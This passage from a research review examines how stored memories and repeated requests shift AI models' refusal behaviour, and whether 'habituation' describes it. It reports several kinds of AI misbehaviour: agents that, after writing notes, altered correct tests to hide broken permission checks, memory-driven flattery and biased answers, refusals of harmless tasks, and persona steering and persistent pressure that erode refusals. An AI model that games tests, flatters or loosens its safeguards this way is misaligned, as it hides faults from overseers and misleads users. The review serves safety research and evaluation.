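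DeepSeek-V3.2 appears in both this study and PS-Bench, with opposite results. In PS-Bench, memory tripled its harmful replies. In this study, its refusals of harmful tasks rose from 47.7% with no information to 56.8% with the biography and 61.9% with the disclosure. The studies differ in their requests, instructions and measures, so the cause of the difference is unclear. But the results show that personal information does not always make a given model more permissive.

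### Memories that intrude and flatter

These shifts in refusals are part of a broader tendency to use memories where they don't belong. PersistBench gave 18 models a list of 4 to 16 facts about a user in the system prompt, followed by a question. In 200 cases, facts from one part of the user's life were irrelevant to a question about another, and the median model used them in 53% of these cases. In another 200, the facts included beliefs or traits that should not have affected an objective answer, and the median model gave a flattering or biased answer in 97%.

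Pulipaka and colleagues built the benchmark by searching for cases that made models fail, so these percentages don't estimate how often assistants fail in ordinary use, but they show that almost every model has this weakness. The benchmark also includes 100 questions for which the memories are useful, and a model's results on these were only weakly related to its failure rates on the other questions. GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rates on the first two groups, while Claude Opus 4.5 made the best use of helpful memories.

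A remembered request can make a model too critical as well as too lenient. In a study by Liang and colleagues, some simulated users asked for kindness after a painful event, and others complained that uncritical feedback had harmed them. After writing notes about the requests for kindness, Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred the user's weaker poem to a better one 55% of the time, up from 21%. After writing notes about the complaints, Claude Opus 4.7 claimed to find flaws in 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%. In both cases, the model turned a request about one situation into a general rule for judging the user's work.

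### One session compared with ten

None of the three main studies varied how often a user had made one kind of request. Shao and colleagues compared an experienced agent with an inexperienced one, Guo and colleagues changed the subject and number of memories, and Yildirim added a single sentence. The test with one to ten retrieved memories doesn't measure repetition either, because the memories were different facts about a user's life rather than records of similar requests.

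Another experiment by Liang and colleagues comes closer. An agent worked through one or more sessions and kept a note across them. In each session, the software's code was correct but its test was out of date, so the right repair was to update the test. The agent then faced 50 cases in which the test was correct but the code had a broken safeguard, such as a permission check that gave unknown users administrator rights. The right response was to leave the failing test alone and report the problem. The researchers counted how often the agent changed the test so that it no longer detected the fault.

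Claude Sonnet 5 did this in 3.2% of cases without memory, 54.2% after one earlier session and 82.3% after ten, so the first session produced about two thirds of the increase. In Sonnet 4.6, one session raised the rate from 11.0% to 52.0%.

The notes seem to matter more than the experience they record. When Sonnet 5 received the raw transcripts of the earlier sessions instead of its own notes, it hid the fault in only 0.8% of cases. Transcripts show particular repairs to particular tests, whereas notes tend to state a rule. For Sonnet 4.6, however, transcripts raised the rate to 44.7%. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) found that even correct decisions can set bad precedents within a single session when similar items call for different decisions.

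This experiment measures whether an agent reports a fault, not whether it refuses a user's request. Models also learn to refuse in training, so refusals may be harder to override than a habit of repairing tests. But if notes about borderline requests have a similar effect, an assistant's caution could change sharply after one conversation and then only slowly as the requests continue.

### What an assistant should store

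The safest default is probably to store the evidence behind a decision rather than the decision itself. If a user threatens someone and the assistant refuses to help, the threat may matter later, but the refusal adds little because it mostly records how one model judged one request. A refusal stored by itself could make a later model more cautious without giving it a reason. If an acceptance is stored, a later model could treat it as permission for anything similar.

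Some acceptances are worth remembering, such as a user's permission to run a routine task without confirmation. Liang and colleagues distinguish a note that keeps the original situation ("act in this context") from one that keeps only "act". A system could require every stored permission to include the task it covers, its reason and its date. This would help with notes that are too broad, but it would not solve the problem, because transcripts keep all of these details and still raised the rate of unsafe actions in the confirmation experiments to between 10% and 60% for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

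Some evidence supports letting memories expire. Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested eight memory designs in simulated office work. Designs that searched widely through old records caused more violations as the records grew, with violation rates reaching 30% to 50% on test requests chosen as likely to cause trouble. A design that favoured recent records stayed at about 10% to 20%. The violations were mostly leaks of private information, outdated facts and unauthorized promises, so the benefit might not extend to refusals.

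Expiry also can't prevent harm from a note that takes effect in the next session. The system should drop a permission when the task it was given for ends, but keep a warning sign for as long as the danger remains plausible. Deleting the original record is not enough if a summary already includes its content, so the system has to track which records each summary came from.

### Deciding without personal memory

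An assistant could also judge whether a request is safe before it reads any personal memory. This would have avoided the added harmful replies in PS-Bench and the added refusals of harmless tasks in Yildirim's study. It would also prevent a forgotten conversation from silently changing the decision.

Some memories should change what an assistant refuses, as in OpenAI's example of the user who wanted to hurt a former colleague. If memory could make the assistant more cautious but never less, it would catch such cases. However, people who had disclosed a mental health condition could then face more refusals of harmless requests. A narrower exception seems better, letting the safety decision use a small, separate store of specific warning signs but not general facts about the user. People whose circumstances make a request reasonable, such as a nurse asking about doses, could still explain those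 circumstances in the conversation.

Instructions alone are unlikely to fully counter the unwanted effects of memory. The reminder to treat memories as references restored less than a third of the refusals the coding agent had lost. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) examines how stored traits such as impatience change the settings an agent chooses for its tools, even when the traits are irrelevant. The problem occurred in all eight models tested, and neither prompts nor relevance filters fully solved it.

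A more selective approach is to check the retrieved memories before the model writes anything. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that caught 97% to 98% of the violations memory would have caused. Judging by its overall scores, roughly half of its alarms were false. The assistant can respond to an alarm by answering without memory, so a false alarm loses the user only some personalization, whereas refusing each time would make the false alarms a serious fault. The monitor looks for problems such as details that belong to a different person, so it would need new training to detect changes in refusal.

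### Testing an assistant after months of use

An assistant's refusal rate over several months can't isolate the effect of its memory, because the requests also change. Al-Tawaha and colleagues demonstrated this with an employee's mailbox from the energy company Enron. Violations accumulated for both an agent with memory and one without it as the emails became more numerous and more sensitive.

In one study, researchers saved a copy of the agent's memory after every 200 interactions and tested the agent with each copy on the same 40 requests. The agent could read the memory but not add to it, so one test could not affect the next. The researchers also ran each request without memory and counted a violation only if the reply without memory was safe. Shuffling the earlier interactions usually left the upward trend in violations in place, which suggests that the accumulated content mattered more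 than its order.

The same method could measure refusals if researchers tested the model with paired requests near its refusal threshold. To isolate the effect of repetition, they could keep the number of earlier sessions fixed and vary how many contained the same kind of borderline request. They could then replace only the notes about those requests with neutral ones.

The assistant should write these notes itself. In *Experience Rot* (2026), agents with out-of-date experience succeeded 88% of the time when researchers had written the history of the earlier task and included a step that checked the result, but only 46% of the time when the agents had done the earlier task themselves. The agents copied the checking step from the written history, which hid most of the problem. Researcher-written memories of careful refusals could hide a change in caution in the same way.

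A single test after six months could also fail to show when and why a change occurred. The service agent that learned to give refunds changed within ten rounds, so tests should be scheduled by how much new memory the assistant has stored as well as by elapsed time. Shao and colleagues recommend testing each update before it takes effect and keeping earlier versions to restore if something goes wrong. Kasneci and Kasneci would also let a system suspend updates to its memory when signs of risk accumulate. Restoring an old version of a personal assistant would also erase everything useful it had learned since, unless the system can remove the harmful notes individually.

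## Whether these shifts are habituation

If an assistant refused less after months of similar requests, people would naturally say it had got used to them. Biologists call this habituation in animals and have a list of criteria for recognizing it. Checking the model experiments against these criteria shows which tests researchers have run, which they haven't, and whether the comparison with animals explains anything.

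### What biologists mean by habituation

Thompson and Spencer published the standard list of nine characteristics of habituation in 1966. Florida State University's *Characteristics of Habituation* summarizes them for students. An animal responds less and less to a repeated stimulus, usually along an exponential curve. The response recovers if the stimulus stops for a while. It also returns after a different, usually strong stimulus, an effect called dishabituation. The decline generalizes to other stimuli, and weak stimuli produce it faster than strong ones. The other four characteristics concern the spacing of the stimuli, faster decline in later series, effects that continue after the response has reached zero, and the fading of dishabituation when its stimulus is also repeated.

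*Habituation revisited* (Rankin and colleagues, 2009) substantially changed only a few of the nine earlier characteristics of habituation and added a tenth, that some effects last for hours, days or weeks. Its definition excludes declines in response caused by tired muscles or dulled senses.

Dishabituation is one way to rule out fatigue. In *Olfactory Jump Reflex Habituation in Drosophila and Effects of Classical Conditioning Mutations*, researchers took fruit flies that had stopped jumping at an odour, shook them hard for 75 seconds and then exposed them to it again. The shaken flies jumped more than flies that had only rested, which exhausted flies would not do. But when the odour had come at intervals shorter than a minute, shaking made little difference, so the researchers suspected fatigue.

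Biologists disagree about how many criteria a case must meet to count as habituation. *The mechanism of dishabituation* requires both dishabituation and a stronger response to a changed stimulus. Smart, Shvartsman and Mönnigmann (2026), in *Dynamical principles of habituation across substrates and scales*, require only that the response decline and recover. They therefore include single cells and an electronic circuit, and a language model could also qualify under their criteria.

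The simplest system that Smart and colleagues build has a memory, x, that rises with each stimulus and leaks away between stimuli. The response is the stimulus multiplied by a factor such as 1/(1 + x). If each stimulus adds 1 to x, and half of x leaks away before the next one, the responses are 100%, 67%, 57% and 53% of full strength, and they settle at 50%. The response recovers only because x leaks away. If the experimenter skips three stimuli after the responses settle, x falls from 1 to 0.125 and the next response rises to 89%.

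### Two processes at once

Repeated stimuli can also strengthen a response. Groves and Thompson (1970), in *Habituation*, proposed that habituation and sensitization develop independently and combine to produce the animal's behaviour. Poon and Young (2006), in *Nonassociative learning as gated neural integrator and differentiator in stimulus-response pathways*, explain that in this dual-process theory, habituation weakens the pathway from that stimulus to the response, while sensitization raises the animal's general level of arousal. Under this theory, dishabituation is a burst of sensitization that occurs while the habituation remains. According to *Habituation and sensitization in primary headaches*, sensitization dominates early when both processes occur, so a response may grow before it shrinks.

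The theory is attractive for language models because their refusals also shift in both directions. In 3R-Bench, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied less often after a request was repeated, whether the forged replies had refused or accepted it. Sensitization to the request would explain both drops.

However, two opposing processes of unknown strength can fit almost any curve, so researchers can refute the theory only by testing its other predictions, that habituation is fairly specific to the stimulus and that sensitization spreads to other stimuli. Nobody has checked whether Sonnet 4.6's extra caution spread to other requests. The predicted early rise is also hard to detect in the 101-depth study of persistent pressure, because nearly all the first replies were safe, which left the rate of safe replies almost no room to rise.

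### The criteria applied to language models

For this comparison, the stimulus is a kind of request and the response is a refusal.

| Criterion | What it would look like in a model | Closest evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline with repetition | Refusals of one kind of request fall, then level off | Safe replies fell from 96% to 30.5% under pressure, but forged refusals lowered compliance | Mixed |
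| Recovery after a pause | Refusals return after neutral text | New chats, which remove the whole history | Never properly tested |
| Dishabituation | Refusals return after one striking, unrelated message | Mixing topics weakened carryover in *Old Habits Die Hard* | Never tested |
| Generalization | Refusals of similar requests fall too, and unrelated ones less | Personal memories raised harmful replies mainly when their theme matched the request | Suggestive, but not a test of repetition |
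| Weaker habituation to strong stimuli | Refusals of the most dangerous requests hold up best | Safe replies fell less for the weapons request than for the medical one | Met, but other explanations predict it |
| Spacing and repeated series | Refusals fall faster when requests are close together, or in a second series | None | Never tested |
| Effects after levelling off | Extra repetitions delay the return of refusals | None | Never tested |
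| Long-term effects | Refusals stay lower in later conversations | One session's notes made Claude Sonnet 5 hide far more software faults | Never tested on repeated requests |

The decline in the 101-depth study has the shape expected of habituation, steep at first and then flattening out. But the simulated user kept changing its message, so the stimulus was not constant.

3R-Bench did keep the request constant, and its results are difficult to explain as habituation. Each model had received the same request twice before the final one, but compliance was 23 points higher when the forged replies to those earlier requests were acceptances than when they were refusals. Habituation depends on exposure to the stimulus, which was identical in both cases, so something else must have caused the difference.

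The history with two refusals is also the closest match to an animal experiment, because the animal responds to the first few stimuli. Habituation would weaken the third refusal, but all eight models complied less often than when asked directly. *Old Habits Die Hard* similarly found that a refusal made the next one more likely. However, two earlier exposures may be too few for habituation to overcome sensitization, and nobody has repeated the test with fifty exposures.

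**Recovery.** A model reads the same text whether the user replies after a second or after a month, apart from any date the product adds, so a "pause" has to be defined by something other than elapsed time.

A new conversation with persistent memory off is a poor substitute for a rest period because it removes the entire history. It is like replacing a habituated animal with one that has never encountered the stimulus. Any effect of the context would disappear, whatever its cause, so a model that refuses normally in a new chat has not shown recovery in the biological sense.

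*Context-Specific Habituation* (Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti, 2021) reviews evidence that habituation in animals can be specific to the surroundings in which it happened. One explanation, from a model simulated in *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation* (Uribe-Bahamonde, Becerra and colleagues, 2019), is that the animal comes to associate the surroundings with the stimulus, so it expects the stimulus there and responds less. Opening a new chat could therefore resemble moving the animal to new surroundings as much as letting it rest.

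Neutral text within the same conversation is a better counterpart to a pause because the earlier requests stay in the context. A researcher could present twenty borderline requests, then varying amounts of unrelated conversation, then the probe. None of the refusal studies did this.

A test of dishabituation would need a run of requests that lowered refusals, then a single striking, unrelated message, then the original request. *Old Habits Die Hard* mixed topics but didn't test this, because the topic changed at every turn and refusals had not declined beforehand. The reminders that restored Claude's usual tone in long coding sessions didn't test it either, because they contained instructions on how to answer.

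**Similar and unrelated requests.** ChatGPT's image refusals did not seem to depend on how similar a request was to the prohibited photo edit, and this pattern doesn't look like habituation or sensitization. The coding agent that refused less after repairing software is a clearer problem for the comparison with habituation, because its memory contained no harmful requests to get used to.

**Strong stimuli.** In the 101-depth study, the average share of safe replies fell from 100% to 39% for the weapons request and from 92% to 22% for the medical one. Habituation predicts the smaller fall for the weapons request if that request gave more evidence of harm. But a uniform rise in the refusal threshold and almost any other account predict the same thing, because requests far above the threshold are the last to fall below it. The study used only one request of each kind, so the difference could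 also come from their wording.

### Whether repetition itself accumulates

Two studies of repeated text, neither about safety, help show how repetition affects a model when it has no user to judge and no earlier reply to follow.

In *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*, Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave six small models a question followed by up to 1,000 copies of a statement asserting a particular answer. They also proved that, under certain assumptions, including an unlimited context window, the model's internal state approaches a fixed limit as the number of copies grows. At that limit, the model gives the asserted answer to some questions, but for others no amount of repetition can change its original answer.

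The main reason for the limit is that attention, the step in which a model draws on earlier text, takes a weighted average. If the question carries ten times the weight of one copy, then one copy supplies 9% of the average, ten copies 50%, a hundred copies 91% and a thousand copies 99%. Going from a hundred copies to a thousand therefore adds only about 8 percentage points. Other parts of the network also contribute to the answer, so the model may not adopt the repeated text even when its share is 99%.

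The experiments broadly support the theory. In the main test, at least 87% of layers had settled at 1,000 copies by the loosest standard, though the range was 34% to 95% by the strictest. An estimate based on the limit correctly predicted whether repetition would change the model's preferred answer in 80% to 86% of cases on average.

This is evidence against the idea that each repetition wears a model down a little further, but not against habituation, which also levels off. Averaging could even mimic one of the less familiar criteria for habituation, that an animal recovers more slowly after extra stimuli. If neutral text follows the copies in the example above, and each passage carries the weight of one copy, bringing the copies' share down to half takes 90 passages after a hundred copies and 990 after a thousand. That is eleven times as much text, although the extra copies had barely changed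 the share. Here the slower recovery follows from arithmetic.

Repetition can also have opposite effects at different points in a text. Wang (2026), in *When More Becomes Less*, repeated a word up to 30 times and measured how likely a model was to produce it next. Directly after the repeated words, the probability rose and levelled off in the three models tested this way. When the start of a new sentence, such as "The topic was", came in between, the probability typically rose and then fell. By 30 copies, it had fallen from its peak by an average of 14% to 73%, depending on the model, and the drop was statistically clear in all 13 models.

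The rise and fall looks like the dual-process curve, but a general weakening of the response to the word should also have appeared one sentence earlier, where the same repeated words produced no such fall. In three of the four models that Wang examined internally, the repeated words also received a larger total share of attention as the copies increased. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, that share rose from about 11% at three copies to 47% at thirty, so the model was not filtering out the repeated material. Only exact repetition of the word produced the full pattern, and Wang does not claim that the pattern works like fatigue in people.

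A refusal involves much more than predicting one word, but the two studies make it hard to assume that repetition always has an effect in the same direction or that the effect keeps growing. An experiment on refusals would need to vary both the number of repetitions and the amount of text between the last one and the probe.

### Other explanations and how to tell them apart

Consistency with earlier replies has the most direct support of the proposed explanations. The results with forged replies in 3R-Bench support it, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Opus 5 complied more often after refusing a larger request. Replacing the model's earlier replies with neutral text would help distinguish consistency from habituation, since habituation predicts that the shift would remain and consistency predicts that it wouldn't.

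A model may instead learn a pattern from the context, such as "requests like this get an answer". Examples labelled as another assistant's work should then influence the model about as much as its own replies do, whereas a tendency to stay consistent with itself would give its own replies more influence. *Who Flips?* found, in a setting other than refusals, that an argument had slightly more influence when it was labelled as the model's own earlier output. Any pattern models learn must also be fairly narrow. A hundred harmful medical answers in the context barely changed Qwen3.5-9B's behaviour on other questions, and harmless examples did not generally make models more likely to help with harmful requests.

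Inferences about the user's intent could raise or lower the threshold, and a shift is most likely to be justified if they caused it. Researchers could test this explanation by adding a note that the earlier requests came from someone else and leaving the rest of the text unchanged. The shift should mostly disappear if it came from inferences about the user, but remain if it came from habituation.

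Earlier turns might also change refusals by changing the persona a model adopts. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, identified one pattern of internal activity associated with a compliant persona and another with refusal. Strengthening the compliant pattern lowered the refusal rate on 313 harmful prompts from 97.4% to 1.6% in Llama 3.1 8B, and from 69.0% to 31.9% in Qwen2.5 7B. The two patterns were nearly perpendicular, so the compliant pattern was not simply the refusal pattern reversed.

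Harmful help rose less than refusals fell. In Llama, 42.2% of the replies bypassed the refusal, while 56.2% were incoherent or gave only partial information. Removing the persona pattern brought refusals back to 96.8%, but Zhong and Li removed it at the same stage of processing where they had added it, so this mostly shows that they had undone their own change. Removing it at a later stage restored refusals to 85.9%, while removing a random pattern there left them at 1.6%, which is better evidence that the persona pattern itself matters.

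Zhong and Li conclude that the models still compute a signal to refuse, but that the persona controls whether the signal reaches the reply. In PS-Bench, by contrast, personal memories seemed to make requests register as less harmful. Either effect could lower refusals without any repetition. The persona study artificially changed the activity of two small models, so it doesn't show that a conversation can produce the same effect. If a conversation did, the model's tone and its answers to unrelated requests should change too. Claude Sonnet 4.5's tone had already changed at the first measured turn of a coding session, which suggests that persona changes don't have to build up slowly.

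In language models, the counterpart of fatigue is loss of competence. A model that has lost competence should fail at harmless tasks, give incoherent replies and show lower discriminability (d'), whereas habituation could leave all three unchanged. Loss of competence is a serious alternative explanation for the refusal rates measured with long padding. It explains the 3R-Bench results poorly, because the histories were short and the models still answered almost all the benign requests.

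These causes can act together, so one experiment would have to vary the replies, the user's apparent identity and the number of requests independently. It should also include harmless tasks.

### Should we keep the comparison?

One reason to keep the term "habituation" is that it describes behaviour. If a single cell or a circuit can habituate, a model's fixed weights and lack of nerves don't rule it out. No one has yet run the experiment that could provide the strongest evidence against the term, with many identical requests, neutral replies and a gradual return to other subjects. The criteria for habituation also suggest useful controls. For example, an unrelated, striking message could help distinguish a weaker tendency to refuse from a model that has stopped working properly, much as shaking did with the flies.

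The case for dropping the word "habituation" is that it brings in assumptions that don't fit. Habituation helps an animal ignore a stimulus that has proved unimportant, such as a train that has passed a thousand times without harm and is probably safe to ignore. But a dangerous request does not become safer to answer because someone has asked before, and asking again may be a reason for more caution. The word also suggests that rest will restore the response, which is wrong for a model whose context is unchanged.

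It isn't even clear which response to test for habituation. Compliance fell over the step-by-step dialogues in 3R-Bench, but that decline alone doesn't show whether refusal became sensitized or helpfulness habituated.

On the current evidence, it is better not to call these shifts habituation, but to keep using the tests for it. No case meets both criteria that Smart and colleagues consider necessary, and the best-controlled result, from 3R-Bench, depends on how the model appeared to reply rather than on how often the request was repeated. "Desensitization" and "sensitization" describe such changes without implying a cause.
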